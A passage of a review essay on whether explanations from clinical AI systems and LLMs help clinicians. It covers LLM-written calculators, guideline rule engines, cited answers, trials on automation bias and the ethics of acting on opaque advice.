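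| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shown one worked example | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task but without a calculator | 69.5% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, with calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up rules or testing | 73.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, with calculators that GPT-5.5 looked up and tested | 86.7% |

The trained Qwen3-8B got 97.5% of the individual inputs right. This figure and the final accuracy are both close to those in the stroke example, but partly by coincidence. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a wrong input. In the other 66, every input was right, and the error came from the calculator or the form of its answer. The calculators have about six inputs each, so if errors were independent, about 14% of cases would have had a wrong input. Extraction errors made only 7% of answers wrong, presumably because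 they clustered in difficult notes or didn't affect the result.

One of the extraction errors affected the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain. The note listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model didn't infer that the patient had high cholesterol, so the calculator gave a score of 4 instead of 5.

A calculator converted a hydrocortisone dose to dexamethasone incorrectly because it searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one and used the wrong conversion rate. It gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. This mistake is dangerous because the program would repeat it for every patient on hydrocortisone. But unlike the missed cholesterol, it comes from a faulty line of code, which a programmer can find and correct for all of those patients at once.

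Calculators that people maintain have errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 in the published benchmark's programs, even though anyone could have read the code. A misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. The factor for converting fentanyl patches into an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too low.

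Krohn-Grimberghe also found that many of the LLMs' failures came from not remembering formulas. When the prompt included the calculator's rules, GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could run Python in both conditions, so some of its answers may already have come from code. GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with its best prompt. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be about 95%. Stronger models therefore probably make fewer extraction errors than Qwen3-8B, although clinicians still need to see the inputs.

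### The LLM writes a new program for each patient

An LLM can write a short program for each case and run it on a computer instead of using a stored calculator. Someone who reads code can then check every step of the calculation. The LLM still chooses the formula and supplies the patient's values, and both can change from one run to the next.

Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working this way, and they don't consider their own 86.7% a significant improvement. The better argument for stored calculators is that a hospital can test each one thoroughly before anyone uses it, whereas a program written during a consultation would need checking on the spot.

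In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed faulty questions from MedCalc-Bench and checked the workings as well as the answers, grading the formula, inputs and arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so some of its right answers had come with wrong workings. Part of the fall may be due to stricter rounding, because the original test accepted any equation result within 5%.

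When GPT-4o was given the relevant formula and had to write code, its accuracy was higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, rising from 44% to 64% on equations but only from 43% to 51% on scores that add up points. A single worked example did better on those scores, at 62%. This makes sense because the addition is easy, and the hard part is deciding which criteria the patient meets.

### Guidelines as executable rules

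A rule engine can go further than a calculator and choose the treatment. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a system called MedDEx in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. An LLM first extracts named facts from the patient's record. A program then works out the cancer's stage and follows the guideline's branches to the permitted treatments. Finally, the LLM writes a plan from the part of the guideline that the program selected.

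The middle stage is repeatable and anyone can inspect it. To measure what it contributes, Lu and colleagues gave the rule engine and an LLM identical facts about patients with lung cancer, including the correct cancer stage, and compared how often each picked the guideline branch that matched the clinicians' actual plan.

| Method | All patients | Cancer has not spread to distant organs | Cancer has spread |
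|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Asking the LLM to reason more did not close the gap. But Lu and colleagues tested only small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a leading model might follow the same guideline much better. They also inferred the clinicians' choices from keywords in the treatment plans, so the 20% of cases where the rule engine disagreed with the clinician include some where the clinician may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

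The rule engine's accuracy depended on its inputs. When Lu and colleagues ran the complete system from the record, it picked the matching branch in 67.0% of cases. With the same rules but a free-text patient summary and a stage predicted by the LLM, this fell to 24.7%. The rule engine's advantage also shrank when the rules left several options open. On a multiple-choice benchmark where the LLM had to pick among the remaining options, MedDEx scored 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the best method without a rule engine.

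Somebody also has to write the rules. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate British cancer guidelines into logical rules. The model first listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, then the rules. For example, one rule is to offer a particular CT scan to a patient who has an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice.

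Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text. Inventions were rare, and most errors were missing details, such as the word "urgent". The translation of the lung cancer guideline was only about 55% accurate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that experts will still have to review the rules.

They also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions. About 89% of the recommendations were correct, and the system produced about 77% of those it should have. Most of the errors came from missing or extra patient facts, as in the calculator study. Missing facts are especially troublesome because this kind of logic treats anything unstated as false. If nobody recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the rule above treats it as absent. The printed explanation would contain "no jaundice", which a clinician could easily mistake for an examination finding.

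Sim and Chen propose a similar design in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs. An LLM would extract diagnostic rules from guidelines, and a symbolic solver would apply them to the patient and print its chain of inferences. They would add the LLM's chain of thought and attention weights for a fuller explanation. This could do harm, because the solver's chain is faithful by construction and the other two may not be. A clinician who saw all three would need to know which one had determined the answer.

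In Sim and Chen's second proposal, an LLM turns notes into a table, and a conventional tree-based model uses the table to make the prediction. A single decision tree is easy to follow, but their examples include random forests and XGBoost, which combine many trees. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, list both among the models whose workings clinicians cannot follow. Sim and Chen have tested neither of their proposals.

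### The LLM proposes and rules veto

Rules can also check a recommendation that an LLM has already made. Software turns the recommendation into a structured order, such as a drug, a dose and a route, compares it with facts about the patient, and blocks any combination that a rule forbids. The logic language that Gupta and colleagues used can express such prohibitions directly, for instance that tetracycline must never be ordered for a patient under eight.

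When the software blocks an order, the clinician can see the exact rule and the facts that triggered it. If the order passes, the clinician learns only that it broke none of the listed rules, assuming the facts were right, and still cannot see why the LLM proposed it.

Suppose an LLM proposes a dangerous order in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the rules cover 30 of these. If the software has the correct facts 98% of the time, it will stop about 29 of the dangerous orders and miss about 11. This is a large improvement, provided clinicians don't treat the absence of a warning as approval. The rules also take less work to write than a full guideline, because they only need to cover known dangers.

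### The LLM puts another model's output into words

In some designs the LLM has no part in the prediction and only explains it. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It works in four steps:

1. A conventional model makes the prediction from 18 items, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, together with information from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts.
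2. SHAP scores the influence of each input.
3. Ordinary code lists the main inputs with their values and the direction of their effect.
4. An LLM combines this list with the patient's notes and some reference knowledge, and writes a narrative.

A clinician can check the listed values against the record, but it is still hard to follow how those values lead to the predicted risk. The SHAP scores only estimate what influenced the prediction, and the LLM can also introduce errors when it words the explanation.

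Adding the medical vocabulary raised the AUC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77, depending on the type of model. But part of what it adds is a vector of 32 numbers with no clinical names, so the explanation groups them as one item. The best model identified only 18% of the patients who died, which a well-written narrative could easily hide.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a second LLM, and no clinicians, to rate the explanations from 0 to 1. The narratives averaged 0.807, and a plain text version of the SHAP scores averaged 0.558. Nearly all the difference came from plausibility, usefulness and how well the explanation helped a reader make sense of the case. Faithfulness ratings were almost identical, at 0.761 and 0.753.

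The narratives also contained information not in the LLM's input, despite strict instructions. A smaller LLM sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and circulation, when the data showed that the patient was not. A hospital could avoid this by showing clinicians only the list from the third step, because fixed code can't add a drug that isn't in the data, though the list would read less smoothly.

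### Answers with citations

Many clinical services, including OpenEvidence, give references with their answers. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a library for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the LLM writes an answer that cites them. The hospital can save the passages so that a clinician can check that a cited source exists and supports the advice, but this doesn't show that the LLM based its advice on that source.

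Suppose the model recommends a transfusion for the 58-year-old by copying the consultant's order, then cites a guideline with a threshold of 7. The guideline is real and supports the advice, so the citation passes a reader's usual checks. A tester could change the threshold in the retrieved passage to 6 and run the model again. If it still recommends a transfusion at 6.9, the number in the passage did not determine its answer.

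Retrieval can make answers more accurate and more stable. In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a database of 19,282 links among facial features, genes, rare diseases and related items. They then had eight LLMs, since overtaken by newer models, diagnose cases of rare genetic disease. When the models had no answer options to choose from, the better retrieval method raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 87.7% on published cases, which were already in the database. On cases outside the database, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 63.6%.

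Song and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied in three of the models across temperatures from 0 to 1. Retrieval reduced the standard deviation by 53.9% on average. This describes only the stability of overall accuracy, since two runs could be equally accurate while getting different patients right. But with retrieval, the models also gave the same answer more often when a question was repeated five times.

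The answers are probably stable because the same question retrieves the same passages each time. Song and colleagues point out that the answers stay stable even when the retrieved information is wrong. If the library contains an outdated guideline, the model could therefore give the same bad advice every time and cite the guideline as its source.

Retrieval can also fail. In one version of the rare-disease system, the LLM had to write its own database queries. Gemini Pro rarely wrote a valid one, and its accuracy on the published cases fell from 25.2% to 1.2%. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark was 68.8% with direct prompting but 51.7% with guideline retrieval. Irrelevant guidance may be one reason for such failures. When the researchers gave MedDEx all nine lung cancer guideline sections instead of the relevant one, its agreement with clinicians'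 treatment plans fell from 65.5 to 49.8 out of 100.

### Why rule-based systems lost ground

Rules are much easier to check, but medicine didn't stay with them, partly because they take so much work to write and maintain. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier languages for computerised guidelines, such as Arden Syntax and PROforma, all required extensive manual work. Rules also need updating as medicine changes. Several of the errors that Krohn-Grimberghe corrected involved outdated formulas, including one for the severity of liver disease.

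LLMs have greatly reduced the work of writing rules and calculators. GPT-5.5 produced all 55 calculators for Zhong and colleagues in 147 calls. Checking them still takes a lot of work. Eight test cases per calculator did not expose the confusion between cortisone and hydrocortisone, and three clinicians had to read every cancer rule.

Patients with several diseases are a harder problem, because guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time. The 58-year-old has anaemia, heart failure, coronary disease and kidney disease, and a treatment for one can make another worse. Ten guidelines can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so nobody can write a rule for every conflict in advance. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Xie and Du that tries to resolve such conflicts automatically.

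Rule writers also can't foresee every case. The transfusion rule has no input for a patient who refuses blood on religious grounds, so it would recommend a transfusion anyway. An LLM that reads the whole note may detect the refusal. Some medical guidance can't be written as a rule. *MedGuideX* (2026), another system that turns guidelines into programs, discards any recommendation that its developers' software can't express as a condition followed by an action.

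Finally, models that learn from data often predict better. Wang, Song and Wang report that such models consistently outperform conventional clinical scores in anaesthesia. They estimate that easily readable models may lose 5% to 10% of their ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, though several of the studies they review found that a simple regression nearly matched or equalled the complex models.

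### Which decisions suit rules

Rules work best when the inputs are measurements and experts agree on what to do with them. Drug doses are a good example. Doctors often adjust them with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood. For an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the calculator built by Zhong and colleagues computed

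(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 millilitres per minute.

A clinician can check all three inputs in seconds and redo the sum. Rules also suit alarms for test results beyond a fixed threshold and checks for drug interactions, where the program only has to compare the patient's medicines with a list of dangerous pairs. An LLM adds little to these decisions except help finding the inputs, which the hospital can often take directly from its laboratory and prescribing systems.

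Rules are much less suited to ambiguous symptoms. Sim and Chen observe that methods using trees and graphs are easier to interpret but may be less effective in complex cases, which are common in practice. A calculator's result can also still depend on a doctor's judgement. The HEART score, for example, includes a rating of how suspicious the patient's history is, and two doctors can reasonably disagree about that rating.

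Choices between harms pose a different difficulty, because the patient and the clinician have to decide how much each harm should count. Suppose that among 100 patients like the 58-year-old, a transfusion would prevent serious harm from anaemia in four and cause fluid overload in six. A rule that counts both harms equally would recommend against it. If the harm from anaemia counts double, the comparison becomes eight to six and the rule would recommend the transfusion. Once those weights are chosen, the program can do the arithmetic perfectly and show every step.

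## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

An explanation, whether it is a program's visible steps, importance scores, citations or written reasoning, helps the patient only if the clinician reads it and acts on it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people AI advice with and without explanations. They measure three outcomes, which studies often merge: whether people trust the system more, whether they follow it more often, and whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The third, called *appropriate reliance*, is the one that protects patients.

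### Trust, following and judgement

Trust is the easiest outcome for explanations to improve. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and felt more confident in their own diagnoses, when its output came with explanations. But a doctor can also become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, so these gains alone don't show that explanations improve decisions.

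An explanation that makes clinicians follow a model more often can increase the number of correct decisions without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and a clinician about 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 56 patients, only the model about 24, and only the clinician about 14. If the clinician follows the model in half of these disagreements, whoever is right, the clinician gets 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 patients right. If a persuasive explanation raises that share to three quarters, the total rises to 56 + 18 + 3.5 = 77.5. But if the model were right about only 60 patients, the same explanation would lower the total from 65 to 62.5.

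In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the study warns against taking the gain as evidence that participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

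### A biased model in 2023

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against better evidence, and it can occur even when the machine gives no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

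*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from such errors. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on.

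Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they used a standard model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points when they used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and the explanations did not make up for the loss. This was even though the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

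This study predates explanations written by LLMs, but its findings are a problem for any kind of explanation. Highlighting a bone as evidence of pneumonia helps only if the reader asks why bone would be relevant. Much of the work on attribution and faithful reasoning assumes that clinicians will reject advice when they can see that the reason for it is bad, but the clinicians in this study often did not reject it.

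### Skin photographs

An LLM can put its reasons into sentences, which are easier to read than a highlighted image. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas. An image classifier gave its answer for each photograph and was right for ten of the 12. Some participants saw only this answer and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

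| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each kind of explanation made good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful, and written explanations had the largest effect in both cases. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, written explanations help on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the participants who read explanations did better overall.

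When the advice was incorrect, written explanations also weakened the match between participants' confidence and their accuracy. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by saying that one half of the mole did not match the other. Because GPT-4V was justifying another model's answer, its explanation was strictly post hoc and could not have revealed what the classifier had responded to.

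The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to do a harder task, which was to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, explains the difference by saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

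This may well be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the headlines suggest. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A better argument is that 320 medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

Adding a written explanation to the AI's answer did not measurably improve the physicians' accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the answer alone and by 17.7 with the explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. But the physicians had a better idea of when to doubt themselves with written explanations than without any AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI.

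### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without an LLM. The other three groups saw either a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

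Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM, 9.7 points more than those with the list and 7.2 points more than those with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. This conclusion can be checked against their figures for how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

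| Format | Both diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who read the list, but no more often than those who saw hardly any explanation. When the diagnosis was right, those who read the reasoning followed it slightly more often if the explanation contained errors. If they had been checking the argument, errors should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

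Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and one extra right answer in 20 can add up to 5 percentage points to a reader's accuracy. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. It disappeared when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, although that also removed the cases where the format could matter most. So the step-by-step version was probably the best of the three to give these radiologists, but the experiment doesn't show that they used the reasoning to find errors.

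### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the clinician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 exam questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

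The clinicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then separated the two kinds of disagreement that an average combines.

| What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
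| Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had reason to be swayed by the citations. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting passage, compared with 66% when they didn't. But no passage can truly support a wrong answer, and the physicians often couldn't tell a source that proved the point from one that was only about the same disease or drug. In 15 of 23 such cases, they abandoned a correct answer.

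With only 23 such decisions, the true share who would hold firm could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The direction of cause is also unclear, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read them more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not test a version of CORA without citations. To settle the matter, they propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only share their topic.

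### Doctors given deliberate errors

Good models rarely give wrong advice, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

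Physicians who saw sound recommendations in all six cases scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw flawed recommendations in three of the six scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis alone. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points per case for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

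The trial report attributes this loss to automation bias, but the comparison group had correct advice, and no group worked without advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from correct advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring clinicians' unaided accuracy first. Even so, 20 hours of training did not enable the trial's physicians to make up for bad advice.

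### Why readers accept a bad explanation

One proposed reason is that people take fluent text as a sign of competence. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers have to interpret a heat map, whereas an LLM gives them a finished story that links what they can see to a conclusion. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, their lay participants gained about 12 percentage points more from written explanations than from heat maps, so the quality of the argument can't have mattered much. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople's trust in ChatGPT-5's medical replies similarly followed the logic of the text more than its accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed with suggested diagnoses more often when an LLM explained them, even though the explanations contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency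 plausible but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly. A direct test would give readers the same reasons in polished and in clumsy prose.

Explanations may also make doctors stop looking too soon. A layperson who reads "irregular border" may start to see one in an ambiguous photograph. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so radiologists choose from it without considering a sixth. This would explain why radiologists did so badly with the list when its first diagnosis was wrong, even though a differential diagnosis is supposed to keep doctors considering alternatives.

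Time pressure is a third candidate. The registration of the Pakistani trial, as copied by MedPath, lists busy clinics, fatigue at the end of long shifts and financial incentives that reward speed. None of the experiments here reproduces these conditions. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, so the effect on a crowded ward could be larger.

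Finally, a clinician may have no practical way to check some of the model's claims. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A clinician can check a claim about the 58-year-old's haemoglobin against his chart in seconds. But to check a claim that his heart failure makes transfusion too risky, the clinician has to weigh the evidence again, which is the work the advice was supposed to save.

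### What may account for the conflicting results

Explanations didn't make physicians more accurate in the skin experiment, but step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, and the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also reports a benefit. The usual explanation for such differences is expertise, and it accounts for much of them. Medical students relied on AI more than physicians did, and experienced mammogram readers lost less accuracy than beginners, though even the very experienced readers lost more than a third of theirs.

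The task matters at least as much. Experts resist bad advice most easily when they already know the answer, but few primary care physicians can name a rare skin disease from one photograph. A person's starting accuracy also limits how much good advice can raise it or bad advice can lower it, which makes it risky to compare percentages between studies.

The quality of the explanation seems to matter less than the accuracy of the underlying model, because neither Xu's lay participants nor Spitzer's radiologists reliably discounted poor explanations. A persuasive explanation helps on average if the model is more accurate than its user and harms if it is less accurate, as the example of the 100 patients showed. Physicians using CORA never became more accurate than CORA, and GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

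A good model does not always improve its user's decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* reports that in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians assisted by LLMs did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but the results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial.

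### Remedies

Many researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Among physicians who read written explanations, they classed 19 percentage points more as deferential when the AI's diagnosis came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that difference amounts to fewer than four people. The label is also crude, because it applies to anyone who was right only in cases where the AI was right. Since unaided accuracy was 11.5%, roughly three quarters of the physicians would have been classed as deferential even if bad advice had never influenced them. Final accuracy was the same in either order.

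Asking clinicians for their own opinion before showing them the AI's may also make the AI less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. But in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians became more accurate whether they used the AI during their reasoning or after it. The main reason to ask the clinician first is therefore to record an independent opinion, which a hospital could later compare with the AI's.

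Asking for a first opinion is one example of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people stop and think before they accept an answer. The evidence on it is mixed:

- Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but the most effective versions annoyed people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).
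- It failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial with medical students, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites.
- It can even make automation bias worse in some settings, as *Who Does What?* (2026) notes.

Another proposal, called *evaluative AI*, is to withhold the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each option. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this approach and acknowledges that it takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple answer. The list of diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues tested was fairly similar, since its justifications mentioned findings for and against each disease. That list did worst at protecting radiologists from errors, but it ranked the diagnoses, which evaluative AI would avoid.

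A less prescriptive format also had disappointing results in a trial with 228 critical care physicians. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a conventional model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose complex cases, where the model's advice was often poor. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

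| Advice shown | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from working alone, but showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, such as a little less fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be among the best. Some wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Counting accepted and rejected advice would miss this, which is one reason Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to judging clinical AI by trust, reliance and acceptance.

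The most encouraging remedy so far gives clinicians information about the model's accuracy instead of explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families, shown with a green, amber or red light. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

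The lights show a doctor where to look, much as the confidence thresholds send doubtful answers to a person. The errors here may have been easy to flag, because other models can probably detect an error that a researcher planted more readily than one that ChatGPT made itself. If all three raters make the same mistake, as models from different families sometimes do, the doctor will see a green light beside it.

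## Is it right to act on advice that cannot be explained?

Suppose an LLM does well in tests, but nobody can establish how it reached its recommendation for the 58-year-old. The clinician still has to decide whether to give him blood. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Much of this debate began with models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a photograph shows skin cancer, so its arguments need testing again on LLMs, which can be asked any question.

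### The case for relying on tests

The argument that testing is enough goes roughly like this:

1. A clinician may act on advice if there is good evidence that following it helps patients like this one.
2. Tests can provide that evidence even if nobody knows how the system works.
3. This system has passed such tests.
4. So the clinician may act on its advice.

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London points out that doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and that rigorous trials are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Acting on this theory harmed patients, and trials later showed that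 it was false. London also warns that choosing a less accurate model can harm patients. If an opaque model misses 5 infections in 100 and a readable one misses 8, using the readable one leaves three more patients in every 100 untreated.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result because it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view called computational reliabilism. They look for four signs of such a process: checks against known answers and real data, results that don't depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts. They also doubt that explanation tools can justify this trust. If a second program explains the first, the user needs some reason to trust the second program too. The experiments on feature attribution support this doubt,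 since random scores sometimes beat the established methods.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and caution against requiring explainability. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that an explanation can lead clinicians to dismiss a sound model because its apparent reasons conflict with their existing beliefs.

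For LLMs, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that the system has passed the tests. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include external validation, which means testing a model on data from elsewhere. The large study of OpenEvidence didn't test whether the tool's answers were right. LLMs' advice on difficult cases also often changed between identical runs, which is a poor result if reliability is supposed to replace an explanation.

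### Is an LLM like a drug that nobody understands?

Defenders of opaque AI often compare it to medicines. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people trust such drugs because of the trials, regulators and doctors behind them, not because they understand how the drugs work.

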